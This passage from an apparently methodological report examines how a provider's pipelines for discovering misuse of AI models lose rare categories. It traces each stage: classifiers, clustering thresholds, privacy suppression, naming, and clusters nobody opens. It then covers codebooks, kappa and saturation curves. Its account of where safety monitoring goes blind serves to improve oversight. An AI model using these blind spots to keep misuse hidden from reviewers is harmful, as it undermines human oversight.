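Here $\text{core}(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and a setting called minimum samples determines $k$. The algorithm builds a tree from these distances and keeps the branches that persist over a wide range of densities. A second setting, the minimum cluster size, prevents any branch with fewer points from becoming a cluster.

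Either setting can prevent the six fake-reference cases from forming their own cluster. Pham and colleagues set minimum samples to 10. Each case's tenth-nearest neighbour must then lie outside the group of six, so the algorithm treats the group as sparse even if all six descriptions are identical. Their minimum cluster size was 50, which alone rules out a cluster of six. The six would either join a larger cluster around them or be labelled noise.

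*GRACE* classified about 4,300 descriptions, or 14%, as noise. Some were no doubt vague or unusual descriptions of common errors. But they could also include as many as 87 groups of 49, each just too small to form a cluster and each about 1 in 600 of all the errors found. Pham and colleagues later repeated the discovery process with a different model writing the descriptions and found the same eight categories. This is good evidence that the common categories are stable, but the second run also left low-density points unassigned, so it is weak evidence about rare ones.

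Researchers usually choose a large minimum size to make the results readable. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) set it well above the default to keep topics broad and prevent them from fragmenting. But a large minimum size can merge distinct themes. *Just the Facts* tried minimum sizes from 10 to 25 and ranked the results with a score that favoured 8 to 12 topics. The top-ranked versions combined distinct themes, such as mass surveillance and chemtrails, into broad clusters.

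The share of items that clustering leaves as noise is a useful warning, unless a later step hides it. In *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026), HDBSCAN left 90.2% of comments as noise, and the researchers used k-means instead because they wanted every comment in a cluster. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts, and the researchers then moved every one of these to the nearest topic. Either choice makes sense for describing a collection's main topics, but for discovery it discards the noise label that would have shown a reviewer where to look.

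A provider can keep the noise as a separate set and cluster it again with lower minimums for cluster size and samples. *ProbeLLM* tests minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15 and minimum samples from 1 to 9. Average agreement about which failures belonged together ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the models tested, which the researchers took as evidence that the dominant failure modes were stable. Rare modes could still appear or vanish as the settings changed. At the lowest settings, the six fake references could form a cluster, but so could many accidental groups of three or four that someone would have to read and reject.

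### Minimum sizes and privacy rules

A pipeline may form the right cluster and then drop it from the results. In research runs, Clio keeps a cluster only if it has a minimum number of conversations and comes from a minimum number of separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish either number. Six conversations with fake references from six accounts might fall below both minimums, and 60 from one account would probably fall below the account minimum. A model then reads the summaries of the remaining clusters and removes any that contain private information. These rules help protect privacy, since a description of what one or two people asked could identify them.

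Safety runs skip both the minimums and this final check. The pipeline therefore has two detection limits, and a list from a research run supports a weaker claim of completeness than one from a safety run. A provider that publishes a list from a research run could at least report how many clusters and conversations the rules removed.

Differential privacy makes the loss unavoidable. It is a mathematical guarantee that the output would be almost as likely if any one record were absent. For any set of outputs $S$, and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, the method $M$ must satisfy

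$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions. Google researchers introduced a system that provides these guarantees in *Urania* (2025), and *SHIP* (2026) describes it as a differentially private version of Clio.

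*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes several places where Urania adds randomness. A private form of k-means limits any one record's influence on the clusters. The system then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops the small clusters. For each remaining cluster, it counts keywords, adds noise to the counts, and has a model write a summary from the top keywords. A baseline of the same type in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) gives the naming model only a noisy cluster size and keywords from a public list. If that list lacks "fake" and "forged", the fake references could appear only under words such as "employment" and "letter".

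Urania can also derive keywords from the conversations, and *SHIP* describes other methods that release whichever categories survive a private selection. Here the guarantee itself limits what can appear. Suppose that a category's name can appear only if at least one record contains it, and let $p_n$ be the probability of releasing the name when $n$ records do. Then $p_0=0$ and each further record can raise the probability to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p_{n-1}+\delta$, so

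$$p_n\le \delta\,\frac{e^{n\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, chosen here for illustration, six records have at most a 1 in 4,300 chance of producing the name, and it takes at least 14 for the chance to exceed a half. Better clustering or prompts cannot change these limits. A provider can accept weaker privacy or collect more data, but at a prevalence of 1 in 50,000, a sample would need 700,000 conversations to contain 14 fake references on average. The other option is to follow Anthropic's approach and do a separate safety run without the suppression rules, which means giving a few staff access to sensitive results.

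### Names, caps and merges

If k-means has put the fake references in a cluster of ordinary ones, the cluster's name may not reveal them. Clio's naming model is given 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. In a cluster of 100, the 50 from inside would include about three of the six fake references. In a cluster of 1,000, there is a 73% chance that they would include none. Even if some are included, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the statements and not just one or two, so "Write employment references" would be a correct name. Reviewers rated 96% of titles accurate for clusters of flagged conversations, and the most common fault in the rest was that they were too generic about the type of harm.

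Merging continues at the higher levels. One of Clio's prompts tells the model to combine the most similar groups until it reaches a target number. Another requires it to assign every cluster to a broader one, however poor the fit. But the prompts tell the model to slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which gives a harmful cluster some protection once it has formed.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' ErrorMap pipeline uses stricter limits. When the model lists categories, it can create at most 25, with names of up to five words. It must not create vague categories such as "Other", and it may ignore ambiguous or low-quality items. These rules produce a short list of distinct categories that a model can apply consistently, but they also make it hard for a rare label to get its own category. ErrorMap processes labels in batches of up to 500, so if the audit used it on 2,000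 flagged conversations, a typical batch would contain one or two fake references.

ErrorMap has two features that can recover some of these losses. It can divide each category again, to a depth of three layers, so a rare type may reappear lower down. The model is also allowed to label individual errors "Other" when it later classifies them, though it cannot create an "Other" category itself. A growing "Other" group is a sign that the list of categories is too short. A small group is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the model may put errors that don't fit into a plausible neighbouring category.

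Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their published list of 17 categories covers 95.2% of 7,049 errors. They left rare or uninformative categories off the list and counted the errors in them as uncovered. The 95.2% is a share of errors, not of categories, and the roughly 340 uncovered errors could include many different kinds.

Automatic measures of coverage can also miss the loss of a rare category. Mukku and colleagues count a passage as covered if its vector has a similarity of at least 0.65 to any topic's vector. A request for a fake reference could easily count as covered because it resembles the topic of reference letters. If coverage is too low, their system creates more groups and merges less. But if the topics also overlap too much, it first reduces the overlap by creating fewer groups.

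Merging similar tags can lose detail. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which several AI agents discussed a problem. A model gave each run three to eight short tags. Software then merged tags with similar wording, including cases where one tag contained another, and kept the shortest clear version. Under those rules, "fake employment reference" could become "employment reference". But the researchers kept the original tags and the evidence for each one, so a later reader can undo a bad merge.

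They also let the model leave a tag unmapped when no category fitted, then clustered the unmapped tags to look for missing categories. This takes extra rounds of clustering and review. But one of their quality measures penalizes rare categories because it checks whether each category covers at least 5% of the data, or about 161 runs. About 71% of the categories passed. Using that measure to decide which categories to keep would delete the ones that a search for rare failures is meant to find. Deleting categories seen only once would also remove the counts needed to estimate how many categories remain unseen.

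As an independent check, Pitre and colleagues had people describe the errors in 200 failed runs before seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they identified, 98.1% fitted a broad category and 93.4% fitted a specific one, which suggests that some errors belonged to a broad category but had no specific category of their own. Describing errors without the taxonomy is slow, and 200 runs are too few to test for rare errors. By the rule of three, an error would have to occur in about 1.5% of failed runs to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

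### Clusters that nobody opens

A category can survive all of this and still go unread. Analysts browsing a large Clio run choose which clusters to open by their headings, sizes and colours. A cluster's average score can hide rare cases. If six conversations in a cluster of 100 contain fake references and have a concern score of 5, and the other 94 score 1, the average is 1.24. When Tamkin and colleagues plotted concern scores against classifier flags, they left out clusters below 1.75 to keep the plot legible. This cluster would have needed 19 conversations with a score of 5 to appear.

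Sorting clusters by their highest score, or by the number of conversations that score 4 or 5, would move the six up the list, along with every cluster in which the scoring model made a single mistake. The provider should record which clusters people opened. If reviewers start with the largest and stop after 100 out of 1,000, they have learned nothing directly about the other 900, where a cluster of six would almost certainly be. Reading a random selection of the small clusters gives some evidence about the rest, but it takes staff time and exposes more private conversations.

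Small losses at each stage of a pipeline add up. If each of eight stages had an independent 90% chance of preserving the fake references, they would reach the final list only 43% of the time. An overall accuracy score doesn't reveal which stage lost them, so each stage needs its own check.

| Stage | How the category disappears | Sign | Check and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The classifier does not recognise the misuse | High concern scores where few conversations have flags | Score an unfiltered sample; extra model fees |
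| Summary | The description omits the telling detail | High concern score, harmless summary | Ask a second question about harm; extra model fees |
| Vector | Cases scatter by topic or blend into one | Clusters divided by subject, or one huge cluster | Describe the behaviour in a fixed structure; another pass over the data |
| K-means | A large cluster absorbs the cases | A few summaries with a different purpose from the rest | Use more clusters and test for intruders; more to read |
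| HDBSCAN | The group is too small to form a cluster | A large share of noise, or outliers moved to the nearest topic | Cluster the noise again with smaller settings; many accidental groups |
| Privacy rules | The system suppresses small clusters | Many clusters or conversations removed | Make a restricted run without the rules; staff see sensitive data |
| Naming and merging | A broad name hides the cases | Generic titles, a full quota of categories, a growing "Other" group | Keep original labels and allow unmapped items; a longer list |
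| Review | Nobody opens the cluster | No record of anyone reading small clusters | Read a random selection of them; staff time |

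## Making the category list reliable enough to count

After a search, the provider will want to count the categories and see whether the number is still growing, but the count depends partly on who sorts the conversations. Suppose the six fake-reference conversations in the invented example audit do reach a reviewer. One reviewer might add fake references to the codebook as a new category, while another might file all six under the existing category of document forgery. Both decisions are reasonable, but the first gives 41 categories and the second gives 40. Similarly, if a second reviewer moved three of the eight singletons into larger categories, the audit would have found 37 categories, five of them singletons, even though users had done the same things. False singletons, which often come from inconsistent naming, also distort estimates of how many categories remain unseen.

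A count of new categories is therefore meaningful only once two coders, independently applying the same written rules, largely agree on which items are new. A coder is a person or a single run of a language model that assigns items to categories.

### What a codebook entry contains

In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) studied codebooks written by language models. They required every entry to have a label, a one- or two-sentence definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and a short paraphrased example. An entry for fake references, invented here for illustration, could read as follows.

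| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Fake references |
| Definition | The user asks for a reference from an employer or landlord who does not exist, or who never dealt with the person described, in order to pass a check. |
| Include | Letters, emails and phone scripts, whether for the user or for someone else. |
| Exclude | Exaggerated references from real employers (see misleading applications); forged payslips and bank statements (see document forgery); references in fiction. |
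| Example | A user wants a letter from an invented company confirming two years of employment, to send to a letting agent. |

Coders seldom disagree about typical cases, so the exclusion rule is often the most useful part. It should describe near misses and name the category where each one belongs. Without it, the two reviewers above could both follow the definition and still assign the same conversation to different categories.

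Coders also have to divide the material in the same way. If one coder treats a long agent log as a single failure and another finds three failures in it, their counts will differ even if they understand every category identically. Tamme and colleagues cut their material into fixed passages before any model coded it. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) built a list of failure types for AI agents, partly from problem reports and code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model that had not seen the list split each report into single faults, and the researchers checked the boundaries by hand. Of the 467 reports with a relevant failure, 301 contained more than one.

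### The residual code

Some items will fit no category, and coders will force them into the nearest one unless the codebook has a residual code, usually called "other". Tamme and colleagues added one to every codebook for content that was relevant to the topic but matched no other code. They also barred the models from writing any further catch-all. Reviewers look for new categories among the items in the residual code, and a second vague category, such as "general misuse", would take items that belong there.

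Li and colleagues instead used general codes for failures when the evidence did not support a specific type. For example, they had a general code for failures that clearly came from outside the agent. It held 77 GitHub records (6.4%), making it the third most common code in the GitHub data. Many of these could be ordinary failures with poor logs. A codebook should therefore separate clear items that fit no category from items with too little information to classify, because only the clear ones suggest that a category is missing.

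Irrelevant items need their own code too. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, tested automatically generated lists of software problems. They treated "other" as an ordinary category because their data contained noise that belonged there. If a provider puts both noise and unfamiliar misuse in "other", it can't tell whether growth in that category comes from a gap in the codebook or a noisier sample.

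Two coders who both choose "other" for an item count as agreeing, even if one saw a fake reference and the other saw an attempt to find someone's home address. Each coder should therefore briefly describe what the item seems to be, because the label alone can't show whether they have found the same new category.

### A rule for declaring a category new

Li and colleagues followed written rules when they extended their list. They built a codebook from 397 failures described in research papers, then tried to apply it to 1,196 failures from GitHub. A failure that matched an existing definition received that code, and the rest became candidates for new types. A candidate became a new type only if several records showed the same recurring mechanism and no existing type covered it. The researchers merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed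 in cause, diagnostic signs or remedy.

After every change to the category list, the coders recoded the earlier records. Without this step, the count depends on the order in which they read the records. For example, a coder who reads a fake reference in the first week files it under document forgery because no better category exists yet, and it stays there after another coder creates one.

Requiring several records for each category keeps accidental categories off the list, but it also excludes any category that has appeared only once. Li and colleagues later coded 69 failures from newer papers and could place 68 of them in existing categories. The other, which involved "context collapse", became a candidate for a new type. Requiring several records is sensible for a list meant to help engineers diagnose common faults, but a search for rare misuse needs to keep categories that have appeared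 only once.

A provider could instead accept a new category from a single item if two coders independently find that no existing definition covers it, and if the category would need a different safeguard from the most similar existing one. The provider would count the category but mark it as provisional until a second case appears. Whatever rule it chooses, it should write it down before coding starts. Otherwise coders may become stricter as they tire of adding entries, and the number of new categories will fall for reasons unrelated to the data.

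### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two coders give the same answer. Some of that agreement would happen even if they answered at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For each category, the share of items the first coder puts there is multiplied by the share the second coder puts there, and $p_e$ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.80 indicate almost perfect agreement, values from 0.60 to 0.80 substantial agreement, and values from 0.40 to 0.60 moderate agreement.

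Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing answers. It can also allow for partial disagreement, which matters when an item can have several codes. Tamme and colleagues used a distance called MASI. It takes the number of codes that two coders have in common, divides it by the number that either of them used, multiplies the result by a weight, and subtracts it from 1. The weight is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only partly overlap, and 0 if they share nothing. If one coder assigns "fake references" and another assigns "fake references" and "identity fraud", the distance is $1-\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{2}{3}$.

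### Why rare categories need their own figures

Suppose two coders read the same 1,000 items and mark the fake references. Each flags 10, but only 5 are the same.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

They agree on 990 items, so $p_o$ is 99.0%. But chance alone would produce almost as much agreement, since both coders answer "no" 99% of the time:

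$$p_e = 0.01\times0.01+0.99\times0.99 = 0.9802.$$

Kappa is therefore $(0.99-0.9802)/(1-0.9802)$, or about 0.50. Alpha is almost identical. If the coders had flagged no items in common, they would still have agreed on 98% of items, and kappa would have been about -0.01.

For a rare category, kappa is close to a simpler figure called positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags. Here that is 10 out of 20. Positive agreement is easier to explain to someone unfamiliar with kappa, and it makes the problem clear, because each coder would confirm only half of the fake references the other flagged.

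Some statisticians think kappa is too severe in such cases. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa's correction for chance treats coders as if they always guessed, though a coder may answer "no" to nearly everything because "no" is nearly always right. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, whose chance term for a yes-or-no label is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items marked "yes". AC1 for the two coders above is 0.99, but it would still be 0.98 if they had no flagged items in common. It is therefore almost useless for judging whether coders can recognise a rare category.

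*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with that of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that it is hard for any measure to show high reliability in a population whose members are nearly all alike. Discovery involves that kind of population, and the coders' job is to pick out the few items that differ. If the coders pick out different items, a low kappa describes their reliability fairly.

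Kappa becomes uninformative when almost all items get the same label. For *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges decided whether prompts from several collections asked for working code or only for knowledge. In one collection, the consensus was "code" for 1,993 of 1,995 prompts. The judges' average agreement was 92.5%, but kappa could not show whether they could tell the two kinds apart. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for AI harms in social media comments. In some of its checks, kappa was exactly 0 because one annotator had given every item the same label. The paper reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together. A provider should also report the number of positive cases, so that readers can see whether the items varied enough for kappa to be informative.

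An overall figure can hide these problems. Suppose two coders sort the 2,000 flagged conversations in the example audit. They agree on all 1,984 that belong to the 28 larger categories and on none of the 16 that belong to the 12 rare ones. Overall kappa would be about 0.99, even though the coders agree on none of the singletons and doubletons, the categories that most affect an estimate of what remains unseen. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends calculating and checking kappa for each category. Averaging those values brings the problem back. *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo*, an interview study, warns that such averages can hide differences between common and rare codes, and that kappa is unstable for a code that only one or two people mention.

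Kappa is unstable in the example of 1,000 items. It would have been 0.70 if the coders had shared seven flags instead of five, and 0.29 if they had shared three. The coders flagged only 15 items between them, and treating those as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval for kappa of 0.21 to 0.76. Narrowing it to about 0.4 to 0.6 would take ten times as many flagged items, or about 10,000 items in all. No useful interval exists for a singleton, so the provider can only have several people read the conversation and record what each decided.

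### Testing coders on a sample with extra positives

To get enough cases, a provider might build a test set with a much higher proportion of positives than ordinary traffic. This makes the estimate steadier but changes what it measures. Suppose each coder recognises 90% of fake references and wrongly flags 1% of other items, and that their errors are independent. If 1% of items are fake references, the coders will agree on 97.9% of items, with a kappa of 0.42. If half are fake references, the same coders will agree on only 90.0% of items, but kappa will be 0.80.

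The coders are equally good in both samples. In the first, ordinary items outnumber true cases by 99 to 1, so a 1% error rate makes about half of each coder's flags wrong. In the second, only about 1% of the flags are wrong. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the effect with 60 eye examinations. Two examiners agreed on 53 of them (88%), but 52 of those were shared "yes" answers, and kappa was 0.18. Splitting the same 53 agreements into 27 shared "yes" and 26 shared "no" answers raised kappa to 0.77.

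A kappa from an enriched test set therefore doesn't measure reliability in ordinary traffic. The provider can reweight the items, as with a stratified sample, and recalculate kappa. But a few false flags among the ordinary items will then largely determine the result, so the test set should also include plenty of ordinary items. The extra positives shouldn't all come from cases that an existing classifier caught, because those are likely to be the obvious ones, and coders will agree on them more easily than on the cases the classifier missed.

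### How people built the MAST taxonomy

MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is a list of the ways teams of AI agents fail. Researchers often compare new lists with it, and some use it as an answer key for automated discovery. Cemri and colleagues collected 200 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven popular multi-agent systems. Six expert annotators studied the logs using grounded theory, drawing categories from the data instead of starting with a list. They counted a run as a failure if the agents did not achieve the task's goal.

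The result was 14 kinds of failure in three broad groups. To check that the definitions were clear, three annotators independently labelled 15 of the logs and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high, but 15 logs are too few to test the rarer kinds. A failure that occurs in 10% of logs has about a 21% chance of appearing in none of the 15. The kappa therefore mainly measures agreement on the common kinds.

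Li and colleagues' pilot produced a much lower kappa, about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the boundaries between fine-grained types were unclear. They rewrote the codebook and its boundary rules, then finalised the procedure before coding everything. A second annotator, who had practised on separate material and could not see the earlier labels, then coded a sample. Kappa for the specific type of failure was 0.65 on 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 on 80 from research papers. Both figures are lower than MAST's, but this list has 65 types, compared with MAST's 14.

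Even a reliable list may not suit a new population. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep private information from one another. Some of the failures it lists have no equivalent in MAST because they arise only when agents have separate loyalties or private data. Three of MAST's failures, including losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record.

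Li and colleagues also checked how much of their material MAST could describe. They matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart. Much of this is due to scope, since their list also covers single agents and broken outside services. They then inspected 50 failures one by one and found that 39 had no place in MAST, compared with 33 when they matched by type. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures, which gives a kappa of only about 0.32. A count of new categories depends on deciding whether each case fits an existing list, and here two reasonable ways of deciding often gave different answers.

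### The effect of grain

A finer codebook has more boundaries for coders to disagree about. Nakashima and colleagues measured this with eight hand-built lists of software problems and language-model versions of each. Three models independently assigned every item to a category, and the researchers calculated alpha at each level of detail.

For a hand-built list of bugs that violate common sense, alpha was 0.82 for the three broad categories and 0.64 for the 23 narrow ones. For another, on problems in quantum software, alpha fell from 0.53 at the broadest of four levels to 0.43 at the narrowest, which had 69 categories. For two others, alpha rose by 0.01 to 0.02 at the finer level. Raw agreement can only stay the same or fall at a finer level, because coders who choose the same narrow category have also chosen the same broad one. Alpha can still rise because it corrects for chance agreement,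 which also falls.

Automated methods can also produce a finer list than requested. The researchers told a method called TnT-LLM to match the size of each hand-built list, but for quantum software it produced on average 3.3 times as many categories, and alpha at the narrowest level was 0.37. A provider that saw only the longer list might conclude that the model had discovered many new problems, when it had mostly split known ones.

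The codebook should follow the rule Li and colleagues used and separate two kinds of misuse if they need different safeguards, even if this lowers agreement and means more work on the definitions. Agreement alone should not decide how narrow the categories are, since coders would never disagree if there were only one category. The provider can report the count and the agreement at both the broad and the narrow level, because the broad count may be dependable when the narrow one is not.

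### Codebooks written by models

Building a codebook by hand is slow. Nakashima and colleagues cite one team that put 328 hours of work into two lists covering 687 items. A language model can write a codebook in minutes, but different models write different ones. Tamme and colleagues measured how much eight models' codebooks differ.

The study used 668 interviews from one organisation, divided into 13,166 passages. An AI interviewer had conducted the interviews on six topics, such as employee engagement and training in AI. For each topic, eight models from five companies read the same 15 interviews and each wrote a codebook, making 48 codebooks in total. Every model was instructed to cover the material with as few well-separated codes as possible, up to a limit of 30.

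The average number of codes per codebook ranged from 15 for GPT-4.1 to 25 for DeepSeek v4-pro. On workload, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote separate codes for working hours, the causes of heavy workloads, protected time, stress, and overall sustainability, while GPT-4.1 used three codes. DeepSeek's codebooks had more codes than those of Opus, which averaged 22, but applied to fewer passages (66% compared with 74%). A provider that changed models between two audits could therefore see the number of categories rise or fall by a third or more even if users' behavior stayed the same.

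Each model then coded every passage three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared codebook, which Opus had written. Because Opus's own codebook was the shared one, the total was 270 runs. Each model's three runs with its own codebook agreed at an average alpha of .76 to .92, depending on the model. Agreement between different models using the shared codebook averaged about .69. Using the same categories therefore removed only part of the disagreement, because the models interpreted the same definitions differently.

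A model can agree with itself across runs and still use the wrong categories. If it files every fake reference under "help with writing", it will get a perfect agreement score and never report the misuse. Runs of the same model share its training, so they tend to repeat its mistakes. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. The four Anthropic models in the audit agreed with one another at about .71, and the four from other companies at about .68.

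The audit had no human reference, so it can't show which codebook was best, or whether any was good. Each model also wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the variation in size may be chance variation that would also appear between two attempts by the same model. The agreement figures include passages that neither run coded. Using their own codebooks, models left between a quarter and two-fifths of passages uncoded, in some cases because the output failed. Workplace interviews are also more straightforward than misuse logs, where people often disguise what they want.

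Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, show that agreement between runs can be high even when the list of themes varies. They had three models analyse one interview with a therapist six times each, and treated two themes as the same if the similarity of their vectors exceeded 0.70. Average kappa between runs ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but none of its six main themes appeared in every run. Two appeared in five runs, and the rest in only three or four. Jain and colleagues kept themes that appeared in at least half of the runs. This is a reasonable way to find stable themes, but a search for new categories also needs to examine themes that appear only once or twice, which may be errors or rare categories that the model usually overlooks.

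Agreement between a model and a person is better evidence, provided the two work independently. In the study by Li and colleagues, the main annotator and a model agreed on GitHub failure types with a kappa of 0.81, higher than the 0.65 between two people. But software, including a language model, had suggested candidate labels during the coding, which may partly explain the higher figure. A provider that wants to know whether its categories make sense to people should have someone code a sample without seeing the model's answers.

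### The objection from reflexive research

Some qualitative researchers reject agreement between coders as a test of quality. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, which treats the researcher's own knowledge and viewpoint as part of the method rather than a bias to remove. In *One size fits all?*, they describe a journal reviewer who told them to explain how they had "attempted to avoid bias", and argue that the demand rests on mistaken assumptions about their approach. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* on the method includes a section on why they do not advocate multiple coders or inter-rater reliability. On this view, two coders who agree may just have learned to read the same way. They may also agree because a junior coder gave way to a senior one.

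The objection has some force in a search for new misuse. The first person to recognise a new kind of fraud may be the only one on the team who knows how rental agents check references, and a rule that requires agreement could discard the discovery. Experts can also disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three experts mark the steps at which AI agents went wrong, and kept their disagreements as data because annotators may reasonably differ about what the agent should have done.

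Defenders of agreement checks make a narrower claim for them. In *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, O'Connor and Joffe (2020) acknowledge that these checks are controversial but argue that they can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. In *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, Halpin (2024) considers agreement statistics appropriate when people who did not help write the codebook must be able to apply it. The statistics risk giving an illusion of rigour when they are used only within the original team.

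A count of categories has to meet that outside standard. Next month's staff must sort new conversations the same way as this month's, or they cannot tell whether a 41st category has appeared. The second coder should be somebody who did not help write the codebook. One expert's judgement can still be enough to propose a category, and to act on it if the possible harm is serious, but a second coder must confirm the category before it enters the count. If coders still disagree after the provider has revised the definitions, it can report a range, such as 37 to 41 categories in the example audit, and use both ends in its later calculations.

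## Measuring whether new categories have stopped appearing

Once coders agree on what counts as a new category, the provider can track how often new ones appear as it works through its data. The usual tool is a discovery curve, which plots the number of categories found against the number of items read. The curve rises steeply while coders are finding the common categories, then levels off as most items fit categories they have already found. Qualitative researchers call this levelling off "saturation" and have used it for decades to decide when they have done enough interviews.

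A curve flattens when no categories remain to be found, but it also flattens when the remaining ones are too rare to turn up soon or when the coder has stopped noticing them. A flat curve is still attractive evidence because reading it takes no statistics.

### Two meanings of saturation

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "saturation" in 1967, in a book on building theories from qualitative data. They considered a category saturated when further data no longer helped the researcher develop its properties. Most researchers now use a looser definition, the point where new interviews yield little or no new information. That can mean that no new codes appear (code saturation) or that researchers have nothing more to learn about the existing codes (meaning saturation).

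Meaning saturation takes longer. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) describes a study of why patients stay in HIV care. Nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand the issues fully. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) gives similar guidelines of nine interviews for themes and 24 for meaning.

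A discovery curve measures only code saturation. In the invented example audit, the first fake-reference conversation adds a category and the other five add none. Yet the provider may learn from those five that some users want a phone script instead of a letter, which could change the safeguard it builds. The provider has seen each of the eight singleton categories only once, so it can't claim to understand them even if its curve is flat.

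### Base size, run length and threshold

Researchers often claim saturation without showing it. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of interview studies in health journals. Of the articles that justified their sample size, 55% cited saturation, and none backed the claim with evidence from the study itself. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a short calculation that a reader can check:

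1. Code the first few interviews and count the distinct codes in them. The number of interviews is the base size, and Guest and colleagues tried four, five and six.
2. Code the next two or three interviews and count the codes that have not appeared before. This number of interviews is the run length.
3. Divide the new codes in the run by the codes in the base.
4. Compare the result with a new-information threshold, either 5% or zero. If it is at or below the threshold, stop. Otherwise code one more interview, move the run along by one, and calculate again.

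The example audit can use batches of 200 flagged conversations instead of interviews. Suppose the ten batches yield the new categories below. The base is the first four batches, which contain 30 categories. Each run is two batches long.

| Batch | New categories | Total so far | New in this batch and the one before | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | | |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | | |
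| 3 | 5 | 26 | | |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | | |
| 5 | 3 | 33 | | |
| 6 | 2 | 35 | 5 | 17% |
| 7 | 2 | 37 | 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 1 | 38 | 3 | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 39 | 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 7% |

With a 10% threshold, the provider would stop after the eighth batch with 38 categories. With a 5% threshold, it would not stop, because a run could add at most one category to meet the threshold and the last two runs each added two. Guest and colleagues exclude the confirming run when they report the saturation point. By that convention, the provider using the 10% threshold would report saturation after six batches, when the audit had found only 35 of its 40 categories.

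Run length also affects when the audit reaches 10%. With runs of three batches, it would do so only at the tenth batch. Base size made almost no difference in the interviews that Guest and colleagues studied.

The threshold percentage is not the share of categories still missing. Guest and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples from each of three sets of coded interviews and measured the share of each set's codes that had appeared by the saturation point. With a 5% threshold, the median was 78% to 83% for two fairly uniform groups of people and 62% to 71% for a more mixed group of women in Kenya and South Africa. Even with a threshold of zero, the mixed group reached only 69% to 76%. These figures are probably somewhat low, because a resample could include the same interview twice and the repeat would add no codes, but they still give no reason to think that a 5% threshold means 95% of the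 codes have appeared.

A run of conversations with no new categories is also weaker evidence of completeness than it looks. Suppose 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations had contained no new category. By the rule of three, the missing categories could together make up as much as 0.75% of flagged conversations, or 1 in 20,000 of all conversations. That limit holds only if the provider decided in advance which 400 to check. If it keeps reading until it finds 400 in a row with no new category, the result will be partly due to luck.

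### Why interview numbers do not carry over

Hennink and Kaiser's review covers 23 articles, 17 of which tested saturation on real data. Those 17 studies reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews, or 4 to 8 focus groups. It came sooner in *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged-care homes that used Guest and colleagues' method, where new codes fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth.

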